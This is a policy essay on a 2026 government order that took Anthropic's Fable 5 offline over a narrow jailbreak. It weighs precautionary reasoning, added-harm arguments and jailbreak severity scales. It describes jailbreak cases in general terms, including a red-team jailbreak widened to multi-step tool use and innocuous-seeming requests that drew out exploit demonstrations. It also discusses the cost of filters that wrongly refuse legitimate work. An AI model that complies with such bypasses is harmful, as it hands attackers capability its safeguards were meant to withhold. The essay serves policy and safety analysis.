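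Officials could reply that nobody knew in June how far Amazon's technique might go. UK AISI's work on Fable 5 gives them some support, because a jailbreak developed there could do more than early testing showed. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, as saying that it took a few hours of access to develop a jailbreak that got harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of testing, the jailbreak sometimes worked for harmful tasks in which the model took several steps with software tools.

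This is one case, and an expert team was trying hard to widen the gap. Nobody knows what share of narrow jailbreaks would widen under the same effort, and testers are more likely to announce the ones that do. The argument also can't rest on the mere possibility of widening, because then every gap would count as serious. It would be more sensible for the regulator to give a skilled team a few days to try to widen the gap before making a lasting decision. Whether the model should stay online in the meantime depends on how much damage someone could do in those few days.

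### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If a regulator blocks a safe model for two weeks, people lose two weeks of its use. But if it allows a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, it cannot reverse the deaths or recall the instructions. Suppose the delay does 1 unit of harm and the catastrophe would do 10,000. Then the delay is worth it if it removes more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. The regulator only has to know whether the chance is above that threshold, not its exact value.

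Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) calls a similar method breakeven analysis in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. He imagines a regulation, perhaps on cybersecurity, that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth adopting even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued for precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody can assign the catastrophe a probability. Someone who judges models by expected harm can accept the first two reasons, because both describe mistakes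 in weighing expected harm. The third is a more serious problem for that approach, because expected harm can't be calculated without probabilities.

But delay can also cause permanent harm. A hospital may never get back patient records lost through a flaw that the blocked model would have found. The case for waiting is also weaker for most hacking risks than for biological ones, because companies usually recover from cyberattacks, even costly ones.

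### Choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. Under it, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A gives you either $100 or a bullet and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose B, because a slap is better than a bullet. If you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might reasonably prefer A, so the rule is attractive mainly when you have no idea of the odds.

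John Rawls, the political philosopher who made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice*, did not think it was a good rule in general. He thought it reasonable when three things are true:

- The person choosing cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has little confidence in them.
- They care very little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.

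Gardiner (2004) limits the precautionary principle to cases that meet these conditions. Broader forms of the principle call for protective measures before anyone has proved that an activity is harmful, and critics call them vacuous, extreme and irrational. Gardiner thinks his restricted version escapes the standard objections. He adds that, in practice, critics of precaution are often really arguing that the conditions are not met. Anthropic's complaint in June fits this description, since it mostly disputed how much harm the bypass could do.

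Gardiner also requires the feared outcome to be realistic. Hopster writes that a doom scenario must reach "a minimal level of plausibility" before it warrants precautions, and notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". For an AI model, a regulator could meet this requirement by showing that the model can do the dangerous thing when its safeguards are off.

A frontier model at least partly meets the first condition, because nobody has reliable figures for the number of capable attackers or what they would do. An engineered pandemic would clearly be an unacceptable outcome, while a list of known, minor software flaws would not. The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy. Sunstein says that removing the worst-case scenarios associated with AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. That is a strong objection to stopping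 AI altogether, but a much weaker one to blocking one model for a few weeks. When Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, customers kept access to its other models, so Fable 5's users lost only the difference between it and the next best alternative.

Sunstein also considers the objection that maximin is trivial, because people should obviously avoid a catastrophe if doing so costs almost nothing. He replies that real precautions are rarely so cheap, which leaves open whether to use maximin when they are expensive. Economists have also objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this because it assumes that people know the probabilities, and maximin is meant for cases where they don't. He concedes that complete ignorance of the odds is rare, since regulators can usually say something about them, such as that a risk is between 1% and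 5%.

Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. If one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6, maximin favors the first. That makes sense if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is a small annoyance and 15 is far better than 10. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not require people to give up too much. A short block on a model that might help someone start a pandemic could meet these conditions, but a long block over a minor coding flaw would not meet them.

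Giving bad outcomes extra weight can justify caution even when the odds are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this attitude from pessimism about unknown probabilities. Others doubt that any single principle covers precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues, in reply to Gardiner, that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his rule does.

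Past uses of these arguments give some reason for humility. Gardiner offered genetically modified crops as a good case for maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster offered nuclear power. Sunstein, who is sympathetic to both, thinks the two examples now look "badly out of date".

### The risks of being careful

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, Schneier argues against imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objects that this is only half of a cost-benefit analysis, and that it requires anyone who wants to act to first prove that the worst outcome is impossible. He adds that it can justify any position or its opposite, and that it rewards ignorance because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine.

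The point about opposites applies easily to Fable 5. An attacker might use the model to shut down a power station if it stays online, but if the government blocks it, a defender might miss the flaw that lets an attacker shut down the same station. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) makes a related argument against strong forms of precaution, which is that every option carries risks, so a rule against taking any serious risk forbids them all, including doing nothing. He does not object to the weaker idea that regulators may act before they have decisive evidence of harm.

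Money and attention are limited too. In his 2024 article, Sunstein imagines a society that spends so much to remove a possible catastrophe of unknown probability that it has nothing left for very bad dangers with a 90% chance of happening. An agency that sent its best testers after every conceivable jailbreak could likewise have nothing left for much more likely dangers.

Schneier's criticism of worst-case thinking is consistent with his advice that engineers assume the worst, because the two apply to different decisions. An engineer designing a system should assume a clever and patient adversary, since a system that withstands one will usually withstand weaker ones. Someone deciding whether to withdraw a useful product also has to consider how likely the attack is and what people would lose without the product.

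His criticism does not refute every case for blocking a model. If testers have shown that a bypass gets the model to give real help with a biological weapon, a regulator who blocks it is acting on evidence. The criticism is much stronger when testers have shown only a mild problem and the regulator blocks the model because of what the bypass might lead to.

### Who has to prove what

During the talks over Fable 5, officials said Anthropic should test its own models, patch the jailbreaks it found and report them to the government. Their reason, Myle reports in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, was that the government could not staff a permanent team to hunt for jailbreaks in every commercial model.

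There are good reasons to put the burden on the developer, which knows the model best, can change it, and makes money from releasing it. That profit gives the developer an incentive to describe a gap as minor. Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). The conflict of interest exists whether or not the accusation was fair.

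The claim to be proved matters more than who has to prove it. Sunstein (2003) summarises a strong form of precaution as being cautious until someone establishes safety. No developer can establish that a model has no bypass, but it could show that a skilled outside team with a fixed number of hours failed to unlock any catastrophic capability. This standard would also require the developer to pay for the search.

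Schneier himself says that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it against the status quo. Before a launch, this rule puts the burden on the developer. After a launch, the burden arguably moves to the government, because people already rely on the model and the withdrawal order is now the change. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence in June. Even Uren, who thought the company should have agreed to reassess its safeguards, wrote that such decisions would be better based on formal assessments of risks and benefits than on phone calls from Amazon's chief executive.

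### Whether any model could pass

In its most quoted objection to the order, Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The security firm Recorded Future thinks defenders are very unlikely ever to find a permanent solution to jailbreaking. The objection is correct if any single bypass is enough to block a model.

The defender can answer by limiting the rule to bypasses that unlock a catastrophic capability. Most models would pass easily because they have no such capability to unlock. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is right, that finding would not have made Fable 5 fail either. Anthropic may even accept such a rule. In its statement protesting the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

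The narrower rule would still be very demanding for the most capable models. It forbids universal jailbreaks of models that can do catastrophic things, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks. So a developer might pass on launch day and fail three months later with the same model.

The defender can accept the conclusion and say that perhaps nobody should offer such models to the public yet. If every developer fails a safety test, the test may be unreasonable, but the product may also be unsafe. A developer can also keep a model from the public and still let some people use it. Anthropic itself chose to do this in April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations.

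That policy would be coherent, but small companies and independent researchers who could not get through the vetting would have to defend themselves with weaker tools. A national rule also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing an open-weight model with the same abilities, and after that, blocking the domestic model would protect people much less.

The rule would also need a written definition of "catastrophic". Recorded Future points out that the government never publicly named a threshold by which Fable 5 was riskier than comparable models. Without a published threshold, a developer could not know before launch which gaps would get its model blocked.

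## The case against blocking over a narrow gap

Anthropic, security researchers such as Katie Moussouris and Alex Stamos, and several policy groups opposed the June order, arguing that one narrow jailbreak was too little reason to withdraw a model. Few of the order's opponents wanted governments to leave AI models unregulated. In the strongest form of their argument, a regulator should block a model when releasing it would do substantially more harm than withholding it, and a single gap is weak evidence of that.

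### Success rates and added harm

This position has two versions, one about how often misuse succeeds and one about how much harm the model adds to what other tools already allow. Anthropic used both in its June statement, writing that its safeguards greatly reduced the likelihood of misuse and made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

The two versions can lead to different decisions. Suppose a bypass works every time, but any free model gives the same answers. A regulator who counts successes will see a complete failure, while one who measures added harm will see almost nothing to worry about. Now suppose a bypass works once in 10,000 attempts, but it yields help with a weapon that the user couldn't get from any other tool. The first regulator will probably approve the model, and the second may block it.

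Success rates are easier to measure, but they are a poor guide when a model has a huge number of users. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million people use a model and one in a million gets dangerous help from it, that is 200 people. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those people learned and what they could do with it, so a low average can hide a few disastrous successes. Defenders of the first version therefore have to estimate severity too, which brings their argument close to the second version. Most critics of the order relied mainly on the second version.

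### No model resists every bypass

A safeguard that learns from examples estimates the line between harmful and harmless requests. CNAS explains that more and better examples improve the estimate but never make it perfect, so the safeguard will always classify some harmful requests as harmless. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, adds that nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, even one that closely resembles its training examples.

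A rule against any gap would therefore block nearly every model. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, and the model was publicly available in June. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak, but GPT-5.5 would still have failed a rule that allowed no gaps. Anthropic wrote that narrow jailbreaks work against every safeguard in the industry. According to Axios, Moussouris said that if this was the administration's best approach, nobody could develop or release a new frontier model.

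Some officials seem to have reasoned this way. They told WIRED that they were no longer arguing about whether the jailbreaks were significant, because the NSA had concluded that there were ways to disable Fable 5's guardrails. If the existence of a bypass is enough to block a model, its severity is irrelevant, and the impossibility argument is a decisive objection.

The fact that no model is perfect is a much weaker objection to any rule that requires less than perfection, because it doesn't show that a particular model is safe enough to release. Nobody can build a dam that would survive every possible flood, but an engineer should still refuse to approve one that would break in an ordinary wet winter.

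The argument is also awkward for a developer that relies on safeguards to keep a dangerous ability from the public. If skilled people will always get through, Anthropic can't count on Fable 5's safeguards to keep them away from what Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic's response is to try to make sure that the jailbreaks people find are either narrow or very expensive to produce. That is a reasonable aim, but testers have to determine whether Anthropic has achieved it, and the impossibility of perfect safeguards doesn't help them do so.

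Rescorla, a security engineer, instead wants policy makers to concentrate on limiting the damage from misuse. He thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, partly because they can switch to open-weight models with no working restrictions. For hacking, limiting the damage mostly means finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them. This approach is less reassuring for biological weapons, because nobody can protect millions of people overnight the way a software company can patch millions of computers.

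### What attackers could get elsewhere

Blocking a model takes nothing away from attackers who can already get the same help from another one. Anthropic tried to show this with a replication test in which weaker models reproduced the Amazon findings. The security leaders who signed the open letter agreed that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese Kimi 2.7 had the same capability, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

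Stamos, who organised the letter, told Axios he thought that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept" (code showing that a flaw is real), but that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. "You cannot give Fable the entire Linux kernel" and ask for every security bug, he said, adding that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. If he is right, the bypass left the model's most dangerous abilities out of reach, though he was leading a campaign to lift the controls.

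One objection is that a narrow gap can still allow terrible harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, warn that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk fields are also dangerous. A bypass that unlocked only real help with a chemical weapon would be as narrow as anything in Amazon's report. Defenders of the added-harm version can easily accept this, since their test is about what the attacker gains. The objection is a problem only for people who assume that a narrow gap must be a minor one.

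A more serious objection is that comparing a model with its rivals allows the whole industry's standard to fall. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found several that measure risk this way. Google DeepMind compares dangerous capabilities with those of "widely available" models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. In the version of Anthropic's policy reviewed, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

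To see how the sinking could happen, suppose a rule lets each new model carry up to 5% more risk than the riskiest model already on sale. Fifteen releases in a row could each add the full 5% and pass, and the riskiest model would then carry more than twice the original risk.

Stelling and colleagues record one company moving towards such comparisons. Google DeepMind's third framework allows it to justify a release on the grounds that the model increases risk only slightly over competitors' models, and its second framework had no such provision. Stelling and colleagues do not show that such comparisons have lowered standards, and they caution that a published policy may differ from what a company does in practice.

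The obvious solution is a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a certain date, but this has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in a paper cited by Stelling and colleagues that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A regulator using an old baseline might also block a model for offering something that attackers downloaded months ago.

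Comparing a model with its rivals seems right for deciding whether to withdraw it today, because the rivals will remain available, but wrong for deciding how safe all models should be. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, as saying "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". That is as much a reason to regulate the least safe model as it is a reason not to single out Fable 5. If officials really thought the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report was dangerous, Anthropic's test gave them grounds to act on all eight models it named.

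Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. Rescorla says the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight models, have historically been about six months to a year behind, though two recent ones are competitive on some tasks. Even on those estimates, blocking a truly new capability would give defenders some months to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first for the same reason.

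It also matters who makes the comparison. Anthropic ran the replication test itself and chose the outside expert who read Amazon's paper. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade the jailbreaks people report to them, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Stelling and colleagues found that a company's executives usually make the final decisions about risk. Gleave's own organisation tests models for developers, so he has some interest in more outside testing, but the conflict he describes is clear. It would also be fairly easy to fix in a case like this one, since an independent laboratory could give the same material to the same models and publish the success rates.

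### When one safeguard fails

Defence in depth is meant to tolerate the failure of individual safeguards. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently. Only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. A regulator who withdrew the model whenever someone beat a single safeguard would be punishing the developer for a failure the design allows for.

The failures are probably not independent, though. A request that gets past the model because it looks innocent may well get past the classifier too. If the second safeguard fails whenever the first does, one attack in 100 gets through, ten times as many as if the failures were independent. When a bypass produces an answer, that request has gotten past every safeguard that acts before the user sees the answer, and the developer has only monitoring and repair left.

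Anthropic relies heavily on both. It said it combined its classifiers with thorough monitoring to detect successful attacks and shut them down quickly. It accepted that keeping customers' data for 30 days would cost it business.

Moussouris's defence of Fable 5 poses a problem for this plan. If the researchers' requests were as ordinary as she argued, someone watching the conversations would struggle to tell an attacker from a defender. Patterns over a longer period might help, for example if one account was used to examine the software of many unrelated companies. But a careful attacker with a few specific targets might never stand out.

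Repair also depends on the developer hearing about the gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The argument from defence in depth is therefore a good one for a developer that can show it finds and fixes gaps quickly, but it shouldn't help a developer that ignores reports.

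### What defenders and honest users lose

Attackers can use a proof of concept as the starting point for a break-in, but security teams need the same code to check their repairs. Moussouris therefore thought that any fix for the gap would also hinder defenders. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". By 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed his letter.

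Moussouris has seen regulators make this kind of mistake before. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to their control list. According to Luta Security, the wording was so broad that it also covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. She also cites the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes that browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption as a result, and that attackers stole data easily.

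The Wassenaar case is a closer parallel than the encryption case, because it concerned tools that help both attackers and defenders, as a model that finds flaws does. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so weakening it was close to a pure loss for defence.

The critics' two main claims are also in tension. They said that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers, and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". If GPT-5.5 is nearly as good, defenders lost little in the weeks that Fable 5 was offline. But if Fable 5 is much better at repairing software, an attacker who gets past its safeguards may also get something better than GPT-5.5 offers. The newsletter article *Alexa, Cancel the Future* describes the same tension in Anthropic's case. The company had marketed the model as ahead of others, then fought the ban by saying that everyone's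 models could do the same thing.

Both claims can still be true. Fable 5 may be far better at large jobs that its safeguards allow, such as rewriting an old program, while the bypass unlocked only a small task that any good model can do. Stamos's account fits this. But someone would have to test the bypass on hard targets to find out, and most of the critics hadn't seen the paper.

They also assumed that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The chief executive of the security firm Nozomi Networks told SC Media that "we must assume" adversaries already have frontier models or earlier ones almost as powerful. This is also worst-case thinking, but used to argue for release. Rescorla, who does not support tight restrictions, thinks AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may do so for some time. If he is right, wider access could make things worse for a while, although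 withholding a model from defenders would hardly help if attackers had an equivalent.

Stricter filters are less disruptive than a shutdown, but they affect many more people over time. Because most requests are legitimate, even a small rise in the rate of mistaken refusals blocks many of them. Suppose 100 out of a million requests come from attackers. One filter stops 99 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, or about 10,000. A stricter filter stops all 100 attacks but blocks 5% of legitimate requests, or about 50,000. The stricter filter therefore blocks about 40,000 more legitimate requests to stop one more attack.

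Whether a stricter filter is worthwhile depends on how serious the extra attack it prevents would be. If each refusal wastes a minute, the total is about 670 hours of work, and a serious attack on one hospital would do far more damage than that. If the extra attack is a teenager defacing a website, the lost work outweighs the benefit. Refusals may also do more harm than a minute's delay when they interrupt security work. Fable 5 hands blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which may miss a flaw that Fable 5 would have caught, and Moussouris points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5.

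She wants to remove only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs. She also wrote in July that the developers of every US model were now under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters to avoid export controls. This is plausible, but she gave no examples of another developer doing so.

### What companies learn from a shutdown

A regulator who shuts down a model over any reported gap gives its developer a reason not to look for gaps. Suppose a company could run another month of tests on a model it has already released. It thinks the tests have a 30% chance of finding a bypass, and that outsiders have a 10% chance of finding one if it doesn't test. If every bypass found takes the model offline for three weeks, the company can expect about six days of downtime if it tests and two if it doesn't, so a company that cared only about staying online would skip the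 tests.

Officials wanted Anthropic to keep testing its models and to report the jailbreaks it found, while its newest model was offline because of a reported jailbreak. Asking for such reports is compatible with taking models offline over them only if officials treat a company that finds and repairs its own gap more gently than one that hides it. Officials also thought Mythos was dangerous partly because no other model had matched it, which gives the next developer with such a model a reason to measure its hacking skills less carefully or to publish less about them.

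Companies already had a reason to avoid written records of a model's risks, and fear of a shutdown gives them another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such records may help future plaintiffs prove negligence.

The best evidence on the other side is that Anthropic then opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks is still closed and confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since the risks covered by the closed programme are no smaller. So the shutdown apparently made one company more open, at least in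 the field where the government had punished it. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic and its competitors now test in private.

A company can also use a bypass report to hurt a competitor. *Alexa, Cancel the Future* argues that "the incentives warp" once a report from one company can end another's launch. Amazon's incentives were mixed, because it sells its own AI models but has also invested billions in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. No public evidence shows that it acted to hurt a competitor. But at least five other companies also complained to officials, and nobody has named them, so outsiders can't check what they stood to gain. An independent test of each report before the government acts would remove much of the temptation to report a rival for profit. It would also protect companies that report a real danger from suspicion about their motives.

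After Moussouris criticised the order, the administration cast her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. That treatment may also discourage other experts from giving an opinion on the next case.

### Objections to the procedure

Much of the criticism in June was about how the decision was made rather than how safe Fable 5 was. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, thought the decision seemed disconnected from any reasoned and transparent process, and wanted Congress to pass a framework for AI. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), wrote that the order was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes a technology being withdrawn worldwide through "a secret letter issued without warning". The public could not read the letter until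 Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

Other critics objected to the use of export controls. The R Street Institute argued that such controls work only where there are physical goods to track. Peter Swire, a law professor, told Scientific American that the administration's real goal was to stop everyone from using the models, including Americans. If so, officials used a law about foreign access to make a decision about product safety, without having to state a safety standard.

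These procedural objections are separate from the ones about narrow gaps, and a government could address either set without addressing the other. It could give a developer written evidence, a month to reply and a hearing before a judge, and then block the model because one harmless bypass exists. The standard would be unworkable even though the procedure was fair. Or it could phone a developer at midnight and demand that a model be offline by morning because a jailbreak reliably helps people make a nerve agent. Most people would accept that decision even if they objected to how it was made.

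The government has a partial defence on procedure. Publishing the details of a working bypass would help attackers, and a real emergency may leave no time for a hearing. But officials can still publish a threshold in advance and show the evidence privately to the developer, the only party that can repair the gap. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but thought the facts were too murky three days after the order.

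Anthropic objected to both the standard and the procedure, but it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process grounded in technical facts. At the end of June it called for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer. Letting a government overrule developers would also answer the complaint that they judge their own cases. Anthropic would need to accept such decisions even when the facts go against it, and a company is likely to support this kind of process more readily in principle than after losing.

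A process grounded in technical facts needs someone independent to establish those facts. In a letter on 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the National Cyber Director and the White House's science adviser about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. If the reports are accurate, the government stopped releasing the kind of evidence that would let outsiders check whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals.

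## The case for grading each gap and matching the response to it

A regulator could assess how serious a gap is before deciding how to respond. A trivial gap might need no action, a worrying one might need a repair, and a catastrophic one might require withdrawing the model. Under this approach, neither the existence of a bypass nor a low average success rate is enough to decide the response. Software companies have scored flaws in their products for about two decades, with mixed results, and several groups proposed doing the same for jailbreaks during and after the June dispute.

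People want a scale for grading jailbreaks partly because new ones will keep turning up. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If officials will receive reports of bypasses every month, they need a way to tell the dangerous ones from the rest.

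### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The scale covers only hacking and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Scoring a jailbreak starts with capability gain, which is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as scanners, public exploit kits and other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower because if a model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the skill to tell which two.

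If the capability gain is zero, the scorer stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however famous or easy it is. Otherwise, the scorer rates three more things.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
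| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

A jailbreak could give expert hackers a lot of help and still be very hard to reproduce, because capability gain concerns skill at hacking and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models.

The scorer then adds the four scores to get an initial level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases, is CJS-0 because it comes straight from common tutorials.

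Reviewers may raise the initial level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is dangerous enough to need a response on its own, when nobody can fix the problem soon, or when combining the jailbreak with other known gaps makes it much worse.

The ban on lowering scores doesn't prevent a developer from assigning a low score in the first place. The easiest way to do this is to score capability gain at zero, because then nobody has to look at the other factors.

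### One behaviour, two scores

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how much a technique's score on the jailbreak scale depends on the date. When researchers found this software flaw in 2021, about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable to it, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*. It is rated 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. A technique that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have scored high for capability gain, but the same technique today is CJS-0.

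The flaw's CVSS score is still 10. The two ratings don't conflict, because CVSS measures what an attacker could do to an unpatched machine, while the jailbreak scale measures what the model adds. The model adds nothing if a free scanner can find the same flaw.

A jailbreak's score needs a date because it can rise or fall over time. If a secret technique leaked, for example, it would gain points for discoverability overnight. A regulator who relied on a six-month-old score could badly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

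### Scoring what Amazon found

Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published a CJS score for the bypass that led to the June order. The scoring here is an unofficial reading of the public evidence.

If Anthropic's replication test is right, weaker models could do the same work, so the capability gain was zero and the finding is CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. But the test covered only the examples in Amazon's report.

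Suppose instead that the technique would also have worked on difficult flaws that no other public model can find. The capability gain is then above zero, so the scorer has to continue. Breadth is above zero too, because the researchers got the model to find several vulnerabilities. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris as saying that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. If ordinary requests are enough, an attacker needs little skill at prompting, and other people could easily stumble on the same method.

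So her main argument for treating the finding as harmless would raise its scores for ease and discoverability. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, a plausible reading would be 1 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 4 for ease and 2 or 3 for discoverability, for a total of 8 or 9 out of 16. With a capability gain of 0, the same finding would get the lowest possible rating. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on whether the capability gain is 0 or 1, which is what Anthropic and the officials disagreed about.

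Anthropic lists exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Yet it said that Amazon's technique, which produced an exploit demonstration, reached only routine defensive work. The two statements are consistent if a short demonstration of a known flaw doesn't count as developing an exploit. Many security professionals would accept that distinction, but Anthropic's list doesn't include it, and an official could fairly have read the demonstration as something the company had promised to block.

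The scale alone would not have ended the June dispute, because the capability-gain score would still have depended on a test against harder flaws.

### Two other scales

Ben Hayum of CNAS proposed a different set of axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic published its own. *Universality* covers whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields. *Depth* covers whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out by itself. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting content is, and *diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

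Three of these overlap heavily with Anthropic's axes, but depth has no direct counterpart. When UK AISI's testers extended their Fable 5 jailbreak from single questions to multi-step tasks, its depth score on Hayum's scale would have changed. Its rating on Anthropic's scale would have changed only if the extension also increased the capability gain or one of the other scores. Depth probably should count separately, because a model that carries out an attack is a different problem from one that answers a question about it.

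Hayum's universality axis also covers jailbreaks that work for both hacking and biological weapons, which a scale for hacking alone can't represent. He gives no formula for combining the axes, which avoids some trouble with arithmetic but means two agencies could reach different verdicts from the same facts without either making a mistake.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so at least three of Anthropic's four measures have a close equivalent in it. The clearest difference is that an industry body proposed it, which gives it a better chance of becoming common practice than one company's draft, though the companies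 whose models it would grade are still writing it.

### When adding up scores goes wrong

Adding scores can make a narrow catastrophe look less serious than a common nuisance. In this example, every axis again runs from 0 to 4. One jailbreak gets the model to produce a working attack on a single flaw in the systems that run a national power grid. It takes skill to use, and only its finder knows about it, so it scores 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. Another gives amateurs slight help with many everyday attacks and is fairly well known, so it scores 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 8.

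Adding points is defensible, even though expected harm is a product of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage each one does. If every extra point stood for a tenfold increase, the points would be logarithms, and adding them would be the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. This would also explain why zero capability gain needs its own rule, since a score of zero on a logarithmic scale means one unit, not none.

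But this works only if the scale extends far enough to cover the worst harms. If the maximum is 4, an attack that barely earns a 4 gets the same score as one ten thousand times as damaging. If each point represents a tenfold increase in harm, the worse attack should get an 8. The power-grid jailbreak would then total 9 and rank above the nuisance, as most people would expect.

Anthropic's scale lets reviewers raise the level above the summed score when one output is severe enough, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. A conscientious reviewer would do so in the power grid case. But raising the level is optional, so a developer under commercial pressure can keep the summed score and still follow the rules. Anthropic has also said that narrow harmful jailbreaks are typically of low to moderate severity because their narrowness limits the attacker, so reviewers may expect a low score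 from the start.

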